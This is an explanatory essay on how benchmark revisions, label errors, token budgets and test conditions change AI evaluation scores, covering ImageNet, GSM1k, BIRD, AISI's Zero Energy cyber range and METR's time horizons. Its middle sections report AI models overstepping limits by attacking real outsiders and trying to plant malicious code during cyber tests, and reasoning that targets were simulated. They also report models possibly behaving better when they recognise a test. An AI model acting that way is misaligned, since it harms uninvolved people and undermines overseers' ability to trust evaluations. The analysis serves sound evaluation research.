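Changing one detail of the selection process moved scores by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few models of similar accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that harder images were the most likely cause of the drop.

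Label errors may have contributed too. Guo found 726 new images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, and 67% of these were mislabelled. Those mislabelled images make up nearly 5% of the new test set. The corresponding figure for the original set is about 2%, so label errors could explain two or three percentage points of the drop. The comparison is rough because different people relabelled the two sets.

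Two batches of test items made by the same procedure may not be exchangeable. Recht and colleagues carefully followed a well-documented procedure and still got a harder test. The evaluator in the running example had some reassurance because she found 5 cases in her second batch of 100 scenarios after finding 4 in the first. But if a different person had written the second batch, she would have needed to run both on several systems before pooling them.

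With language models, there was a stronger suspicion that test items had leaked into training data. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems modelled on the popular GSM8k benchmark. They checked more carefully than most that the difficulty matched. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, human solvers completed an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

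Some models nevertheless scored up to eight points lower on the new problems. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to lose more, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests partial memorisation. The old GSM8k scores were therefore good evidence of some models' ability but overstated that of others. An inflated score could still reflect some real ability. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved over half of the new problems, none of which it could have seen.

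Writing new items by hand is slow, so recent projects use AI systems to do it. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method for updating MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. AI agents find recent pictures, write questions and check the answers with software tools. An update of about 5,900 questions costs around $30 and takes one to two hours. In manual checks of random samples, 96% of the answers were correct.

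Liu and colleagues compared six models on the old and new versions. The rank correlation for overall scores was 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. With six models, three pairs of neighbours swapping places would give this figure. For scores on individual skills, the correlation was only 0.43, so the old results are a much poorer guide to which model is best at, say, reading text in images.

A second update used different AI models, from the Qwen family, for part of the work. Its ranking had the same correlation with the original, but the top of the ranking changed in the published scores.

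| Model | First update | Update built with Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 83.1% (1st) | 80.0% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-VL | 83.0% (2nd) | 80.8% (2nd) |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.4% (3rd) | 82.5% (1st) |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.2% (4th) | 74.3% (4th) |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 74.8% (5th) | 72.1% (5th) |
| InstructBLIP | 73.9% (6th) | 70.7% (6th) |

Both updates separate the three stronger models from the three weaker ones, but they rank the stronger three in opposite orders. Qwen3-VL came first in the version that it and other Qwen models had helped to build, though one case isn't enough to tell whether their involvement was the reason.

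### Why an order can outlast a level

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how all the scores can fall while the order survives. Each classifier has a skill, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Then

accuracy = Φ((skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the one in item response theory. A new test set changes μ and σ but leaves each skill as it was. Every accuracy moves, but a more skilled model still scores higher than a less skilled one. If only μ changes, every model loses the same amount on the scale Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which undoes the curve.

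The CIFAR-10 scores fit this closely.

| Classifier | Old test | New test | Loss in points | Loss on the Φ⁻¹ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.44 |
| Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

A single increase in difficulty accounts for nearly all of the losses, even though they look very unequal in percentage points. Recht and colleagues argue that if newer models owed their scores to tuning on the old images, they should have lost more than older ones, but they lost fewer points. A harder test would produce smaller losses near the top of the scale anyway, so the last column is a fairer comparison, and it shows no extra loss for the best model. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every score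 by a similar amount, and they present their model of difficulty as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

In the model, one skill determines success on both versions. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a case where this assumption fails in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. They took a random sample of 100 questions from BIRD, which tests whether an agent can turn an English question into a database query. They corrected 48 of the questions and ran 16 agents on both versions. The correlation between the agents' rankings on the two versions was only 0.32. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second place to eleventh.

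The annotators' mistakes had rewarded some agents and penalised others. In several questions, the reference query counted duplicates that it should have counted once. CHESS answered these correctly and lost marks for it. Another agent, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake as the annotators on two of them and lost those marks after the correction. On average, the corrections turned 16 of an agent's failures into passes and eight of its passes into failures. The old benchmark partly measured agreement with the annotators rather than skill at writing correct queries. Exact ranks are not very reliable with 16 agents and 100 questions, but sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes in rank, because the ranking on the uncorrected sample had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set.

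A high correlation can also hide changes that matter to a buyer. The models in the ImageNet study scored between 21% and 83% on the original test, and almost any reasonable set of photographs would put the best above the worst. The old ranking is much less useful to a company choosing between two leading models that differ by half a percentage point.

### Thresholds and choices

Suppose three systems misbehave in 2%, 4.5% and 9% of the old scenarios. The redesign multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by 5.3 for each, as it did for the evaluator's own system. The new rates are about 10%, 20% and 34%. A customer who wants the best-behaved system would choose the same one under either suite. A regulator who approves any system below 15% would approve all three under the old suite but only the first under the new one.

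A safety threshold therefore depends on the level of a score, and a revision can invalidate it even if the ranking of systems stays the same. In tests of dangerous capabilities, faulty items also usually make a system look weaker than it is. If a developer had promised extra precautions for any agent that completed half of WorkBench, GPT-4 would not have triggered them at 49% but would have at 57%. OpenAI says that it uses evaluation results in deployment decisions, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. When the items change, whoever set the threshold needs to revisit the reason for it. If they chose 50% because an agent with that score seemed able to do some particular harm, they have to work out what score now corresponds to that ability.

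A choice between models depends mainly on their order, so an old ranking is often still useful after its scores are out of date. The ranking is more trustworthy if the gap between the models was large and if other models have kept their ranks under the same revision. But a ranking can't establish whether the best system is good enough, or how fast systems are improving. The speed of progress depends on the size of the gaps between scores, as the WorkBench figures show.

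### Real use and missing models

Running the same models on two suites shows how the suites differ, but not which better predicts behaviour in use. The corrected WorkBench is plainly fairer than the old one, but both have an inbox of 500 emails, while a real one may have many thousands and a lot of spam. For that reason, Styles and Miller consider even the corrected completion rates optimistic. In physics, the gap between test and use remained wide after the corrections. Ansari and colleagues also gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none.

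New test questions do not help if the type of question is out of date. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that this has happened to text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer in a few hours. A new set of such questions might still fail to distinguish the leading models, even if none of the questions had leaked.

An evaluator who has kept an older model's answers can apply a corrected answer key to them years later. If the wording changed or the items are new, she has to run the model again, and the provider may have withdrawn it. A corrected key is also of limited use when only total scores survive. For CritPt, one of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues had access to published averages but not to a record of which answers the original grader had marked wrong, so they could not count the grader's mistakes.

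The evaluator can estimate a missing score from models that ran on both versions. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues give the formula

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so a lost model that once scored 70% would probably score about 57.5% on the new images. The estimate is credible because dozens of very different models lie close to that line. No such line exists for the corrected BIRD questions. An agent called GSR had ranked above CHESS on the old version, but its score rose by only 3% of its old value, while that of CHESS rose by 31%. If either agent had been unavailable, its old score would have been a poor guide to the new one.

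## The same tasks under changed conditions

Changing the test conditions can also raise or lower a score, even when every item stays the same. Such changes mostly make a test of ability easier or harder, but in a test of misbehaviour they can also affect whether the system recognises that it is being tested.

### Time, tokens and software

Many evaluators give an agent a token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write in a run. In one comparison, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 attempted two simulated cyberattacks, one of 32 steps and one of seven, under different budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same amount to performance, which had not levelled off.

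An evaluator can use a regular pattern like this to compare results from different budgets. In an invented example, a model completes 8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 12 with 100 million. On a logarithmic scale, 32 million is halfway between those budgets, so she would expect the model to complete about 10 steps with 32 million tokens. She can compare that estimate with the score of an older model that ran only at 32 million. The pattern is not useful far outside the budgets tested, since no model can complete more than 32 steps.

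With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the longer attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the newer model had run with ten times the budget, some of the rise would have come from the larger budget. Newer agent software can also raise scores, and it probably accounted for six of the 14 points that GPT-4 gained on WorkBench.

A limit can even determine whether two models look equal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

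| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two Astra models have the same perfect score only because AISI let the runs go on long enough. With a 24-hour limit, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would still have succeeded, compared with at most five of GPT-6 Astra's 11. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

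### A head start on Zero Energy

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI also disclosed that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they started out much like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

The 12 successes are as real as before, but they support a different claim. For an attacker starting outside,

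P(compromise) = P(gaining a foothold) × P(compromise, given a foothold).

The 12 runs are evidence almost entirely about the last factor, though a reader who didn't know about the error would take them as evidence about the whole product. With a uniform prior, 12 successes in 12 runs give that factor a mean of 13/14, or 93%. If GPT-6.2 Astra could gain a foothold 90% of the time, its overall chance would be about 84%. If it could do so 20% of the time, the chance would be about 19%. The test gives little help in choosing between these figures, beyond a general impression of the model's skill.

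Assuming GPT-5.6 Sol had the same accidental head start, its failures are stronger evidence of its limits than they would have been under the intended conditions, because a model that fails from inside the network would be unlikely to do better from outside. The faulty grader in the earlier example made both passes and failures weaker evidence, whereas an accidental advantage does this only to passes.

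AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range. If the rest of the network stays much the same, the 12 old runs will still be usable as results for an attacker with a foothold.

Other conditions limit what the result supports. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable for what the models can do in this environment, since better prompts or more time could only reveal more ability. But the result is not a minimum success rate against a company that is defending itself.

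### The July incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

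Nine in 43 is 21%, but the conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards. According to Cyber Daily, it had also misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which AISI believed pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. The 21% is therefore evidence about what Mythos 5 does when it is stuck, has internet access and has no explicit instruction to leave outsiders alone. AISI said that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to The Record.

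Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it attacked them only because it thought they were simulated, the incident might be weak evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that in August, AISI did not yet know how far the model had believed they were simulated.

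### Replaying it with a real target

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI. When an agent works on a long job, its software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access supplied the responses to the model's actions, so nobody could be harmed.

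Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about its situation. With about four or more additions, it said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task.

Suppose the model attacked because it believed its target was simulated, and convincing evidence that the target was real would stop it half the time. The probability of 25 attacks in 25 runs would then be about one in 34 million, so the replay rules out the reassuring explanation that the model would generally have stopped if it had known the target was real. The replay does not exclude a small effect, because if the evidence would stop the model only one time in ten, the probability would be 7%.

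Mythos 5's answers to the direct questions are evidence against the objection that it may have recognised the replay and attacked because it knew that nothing was real. So are the results of a larger set of simulated tests, described below, in which it said in fewer than 10% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers put the information into a summary that also described an attack already under way. A warning in the original instructions might have worked better. They had also replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones, so all the replays started from a fairer description than the model had in July. The replays therefore cannot show how much those words contributed to the incident.

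An explicit instruction not to attack did make a large difference. When the researchers added a section with this instruction, the model attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, down from 25 in July. Three is still disturbing, but the drop shows how much the July count could depend on the missing instruction. An evaluator who adds such an instruction to her suite should not compare the new rate directly with the old one.

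The wording of the question also affected how many models showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of seven models answered yes, in situations where they often attacked, when asked whether continuing would harm a real person. Only three of the seven showed a clear gap when asked just whether the target was real.

### Two kinds of recognition

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a stated target and an opportunity to attack an outsider. Every exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider.

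| Model | Runs | Reached the last stage | Main reason the model gave for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
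| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The exercises, the starting point and the definition of misconduct all differ from July's, so Mythos 5's 60% is not a rise from the 21% recorded then. The zero rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 also have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected an attack to be impractical, so its rate could well rise with fewer obstacles. A rise is much less likely for Opus 5.5 if its stated reasons are the real ones.

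Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit of a million tokens before their planned end. Opus 4.8 reasons at great length, and this test, unlike the July test, did not use summaries to keep long runs going. The attacks already counted would still count if the runs had continued, so a full-length test could only have produced the same rate or a higher one.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness from evaluation awareness, which can bias such tests in opposite directions. A model with simulation awareness works out that the services or people it is dealing with aren't real. It may then do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates its misbehaviour. A model with evaluation awareness works out that someone is testing its conduct and may behave better than usual, so the test understates its misbehaviour.

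Simulation awareness is a particular problem for GPT-6 Astra. It stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it took an attack to the last stage in 32%, so at least 21% of runs contained both. This means well over half of its completed attacks came in runs where it said the results were fake. These attacks still went against its instructions, but the 32% is a poor estimate of what it would do on the real internet, and the runs without such a statement are too few to give a better one.

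Discarding every attack by a model that says it is in a simulation would be a mistake, because models also say this in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Suppose one transcript in 100 comes from a test, and a model says it is in a simulation in 24% of tests (the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol called its tool results fabricated) and in 0.76% of real use. Then only about a quarter of the transcripts with such a statement would come from tests. The two rates come from different measurements and the one-in-100 figure is invented, but the example shows why the statement alone is weak evidence of a test.

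The statement also may not explain why the model acted as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models used when asked whether the July target was real, all supporting the convenient answer that it was not. Mythos 5, for example, treated signs that the developer used AI coding tools as evidence that the developer was a bot. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

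### Better training or better recognition?

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from recognising the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training.

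A clean record shows less if the model recognised the test. Opus 5.5 completed no attacks in 300 runs. If it never recognised the test, and the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on its rate of completed attacks would be about 1%. If it recognised the test in 90% of runs, only the other 30 would be evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the upper limit for those conditions would be nearly 10%. If it always recognised the test, the clean record would support only {S, C}, the possibility that the model is sound either everywhere or only in recognised tests.

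Still, recognition would have to be almost universal to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that Opus 5 is no better than Mythos 5 when it suspects nothing, attacking in 60% of those runs, and that it never attacks when it recognises a test. It would then have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%. On the same assumptions, Mythos 5.1 would have to recognise it in 99.5% of runs to reach 0.3%. If these models voiced suspicion less often than that, either they often recognised the test without mentioning it or training accounts for some of the improvement.

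A model may recognise a test without saying so. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Still, an evaluator who looks only at what a model volunteers could badly underestimate how often it recognises a test, so she can't rule out recognition just by selecting the runs in which a newer model voiced no suspicion. Those runs may also be the ones with the weakest temptations.

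An experiment that changes recognition and leaves the temptation alone would be much more informative.

| Experiment | Expected if training explains the improvement | Expected if recognition explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the exercises realistic enough that newer models seldom suspect a test | Their attack rates stay near zero | Their attack rates rise towards 60% |
| Suppress recognition inside a newer model by altering its internal activity | Its attack rate stays near zero | Its attack rate rises towards 60% |
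| Tell Mythos 5 that it is in a test of alignment | Its attack rate stays near 60% | Its attack rate falls towards zero |

The third experiment is the easiest to run but the least conclusive. If Mythos 5 behaved well after being told, recognition would be enough to produce good behaviour, but the newer models might also have improved for other reasons. The second experiment needs a comparison in which the researchers alter unrelated activity by a similar amount, because any crude interference with a model could change its behaviour. The first comes closest to answering the evaluator's question, provided she can show that recognition fell.

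The result could also lie in between. Suppose Opus 5 suspected a test as rarely as Mythos 5 did and attacked in 15% of runs. Its rate would be 45 points below Mythos 5's 60%, compared with the observed improvement of 59 points. Training would then account for about three-quarters of the improvement, and recognising tests for the rest.

Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from real work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* mentions an OpenAI simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent. Such tasks should look much more like ordinary use than invented exercises do. If a model suspects a simulation in about 0.76% of these tasks, the same rate as in real traffic, it probably can't easily distinguish them from real ones.

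A drawback of testing on ordinary work is that it rarely gives the model a strong reason to misbehave. If a model misbehaved in one task in 10,000, then 54,000 tasks would produce about five cases. A hundred scenarios written to elicit misbehaviour could reveal more about how the model behaves under pressure, but it might also recognise them as tests more easily.

### Counting incidents without the internet

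In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. By then its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of September that the company had already cut off most outbound internet traffic, so the test conditions may have changed in stages. AISI also no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

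These precautions protect outsiders but break the series of incident counts. The expected number of recorded incidents is roughly

runs × P(real access) × P(misconduct, given access) × P(detection).

Only the third factor describes the model. If the second factor falls to zero, so does the count, no matter how badly the model would behave. A count of zero after October is therefore not evidence that newer models are safer than older ones.

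The earlier counts were already hard to turn into rates. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. A set of transcripts that this search had missed contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Dividing incidents by transcripts gives one in 47,000 for the first search and one in 120 million for the later scan, although the number of known incidents had risen. The rate fell because the later scan covered a vast number of transcripts in which the model had no chance to gain such access.

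The conditions also differed from those at AISI. In Anthropic's four cases, the instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In AISI's July test, the internet access was deliberate. Combining the two sets of incidents would mix models acting on false information about their situation with models that had not been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

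To continue the series, an evaluator could count attempts instead of effects. She could go back to the older runs with internet access, record every action that would have reached an outsider, and count the same kinds of action in new runs where a simulator supplies the responses. She would also have to check how often the models recognise the simulator. Otherwise, when a model like GPT-6 Astra acts differently in the new runs, she won't know whether the model has changed or has noticed that it no longer has internet access.

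## How evaluators have handled revised suites

The nonprofit METR tests how well AI models can work on their own, mainly at programming. It revised its main suite in January 2026 and again in November, and it published enough about the January revision for others to check how it changed the scores.

### The 50% time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which we should expect the model to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

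To measure length, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which METR wrote out in a technical post in March 2026:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a two-hour task and 33% for a four-hour task.

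These percentages are averages over many tasks. According to METR, when GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Replacing some tasks with others of the same length can therefore change a model's horizon even if the model stays the same.

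### The January 2026 revision

In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* lists 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 tasks with a new definition, a new human completion time or both. Many of the faults in the old suite were familiar, such as confusing instructions, scoring errors and tasks that a model could pass by a trick. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

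METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models with an old estimate. Some of the rest were no longer available, some (such as GPT-3) would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some had never been near the front of the field. The new estimates were higher for some models and lower for others.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
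| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single conversion factor fits these figures. An evaluator who had re-run only Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have concluded that the revision hardly mattered. A straight line through the logarithms of the seven pairs gives, in minutes,

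new horizon ≈ 0.35 × (old horizon)^1.26.

The two scales agree at about an hour. The new suite tends to lower model horizons below that point and raise those above it, so a doubling on the old scale is about 1.26 doublings on the new one.

This explains most of the change in METR's best-known statistic, the time it takes for the leading models' horizon to double. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell 21%, from 165 days to 131, and 165 divided by 1.26 is 131. GPT-4 (version 1106) and GPT-5, the pair that moved furthest apart, were separated by 4.0 doublings on the old suite and are separated by 5.9 on the new one.

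*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary by an outside reader, treated the faster estimate of AI progress as the most important news in the update and put the current pace at about tenfold a year. But METR had re-tested existing models, so the revision couldn't show that progress had sped up. At most, it could show that the old suite had understated the pace all along, and only if the new tasks are a better sample. The estimate also depends on the period chosen. For models since 2024, the old suite had already given a doubling time of 109 days, or about tenfold a year, and the new suite gives 89 days, or about seventeenfold.

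METR reports almost no change in the doubling time since 2019, which is 196 days on both versions of the suite. This agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because both trend lines start from the same three points. METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it used their old ones in the new series. If the new suite stretched those models' estimates too, the long-run doubling time would be nearer 155 days. It may well not have, because the weakest models' estimates depend mostly on very short tasks, and METR added none of those.

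### Separating the tasks from the software

When METR revised its task suite, it also changed its harness from its own Vivaria to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. To find out how much each change mattered, METR ran three models on the old and new suites in both harnesses.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
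| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

For o3, switching to the new tasks in the old harness raised the horizon by 23%, and then switching to the new harness raised it by another 3%. If the harness is changed first, it lowers the horizon by 17%, and the new tasks then raise it by 53%. The total rise is 27% either way, but the split between tasks and harness depends on the order, because changing the harness made a difference on the old tasks and almost none on the new ones. Averaging the two orders on a logarithmic scale attributes a 37% rise to the tasks and an 8% fall to the harness.

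METR concludes that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the changes. That fits the results for o3, but GPT-4o's horizon fell by nearly half, with the tasks and the harness contributing about equally under the same averaging. Because a harness can suit one model and hinder another, one model's crossed runs are a poor basis for correcting every model's scores.

Some of these differences are due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on the old tasks rose 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes, when only the harness changed, yet METR reports a statistically significant difference in success rates only for GPT-4o and o3. A change that large can apparently come mostly from random variation between runs.

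### Error bars when suites overlap

METR notes that the new horizons generally fall inside the old confidence intervals. This is weak evidence that the two versions agree. METR warns that the intervals for the doubling time show how far an estimate might move if somebody drew an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the January suite kept 155 of the old 170 tasks, 102 of them unchanged.

Two polls that interview mostly the same people should agree much more closely than two polls of different people, because an unlucky sample skews both in the same way. A gap that would be unremarkable between separate samples may therefore need an explanation when the samples mostly overlap.

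In symbols, if two estimates have standard errors s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r, the standard error of their difference is

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂).

For simple averages over items, the correlation r between results on two suites is the number of shared items divided by the square root of the product of the suite sizes. With 155 shared tasks, r is 155/√(170 × 228), or 0.79. METR's 95% intervals for the doubling time since 2023 are 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 on the new one. If the suites had no tasks in common, the change from 165 days to 131 would be 1.4 standard errors, which is not unusual. With a correlation of 0.79 it is 3.0 standard errors, and if only the 102 unchanged tasks count as shared, it is still about 2.0. The calculation is rough, since a doubling time is not a simple average and the two trends use slightly different models, but it suggests that the new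 tasks differ systematically from the old. METR likewise attributes the shift to a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria.

The comparison of harnesses has the same problem in an extreme form, because both harnesses run the same tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, but the lower figure is still well inside the published interval of 4.2 to 18.1. METR found the difference only by comparing the model's success rate task by task, which removes the variation due to which tasks were sampled.

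In another METR post from January, one of the original study's main authors explains that METR can compare two models on one suite somewhat more precisely than it can measure either alone, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. The same author had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

### What a scale of human time assumes

Within months, the January suite had become too easy for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

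The choice of statistical method matters more for models whose abilities are near the top of a suite's difficulty range. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, a penalty that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR had kept the results, so it could refit the curves without running any model again.

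The March post also reports that when METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved on its real results. A steep fitted curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can drop steeply where the model actually starts to fail more often. So an evaluator who repairs some faulty easy tasks could lower the horizon of a model that now passes more of them.

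A few tasks can have a large effect too. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, although most models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of the same kind, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model had seen them.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the data, using all 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that each doubling added a nearly constant amount of difficulty over most of the range, but that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from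 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a version of METR's did, on all 12 measures they used.

GPT-4's two estimates, 8.5 and 3.6 minutes, both lie in the flat stretch. If success there barely depends on how long a task takes humans, the data give only a rough estimate of the task length at which GPT-4 succeeds half the time. The 57% fall between them is therefore less dramatic than it looks, though it still steepened METR's trend line.

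Despite the criticism, METR's old figures can still serve as measures of ability, even where the label in minutes is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, their estimates were almost identical to METR's published horizons. Their warning about longer tasks is harder to answer, because tasks of 50 or 100 hours may not continue the straight line, and a method that assumes the line can't detect a bend.

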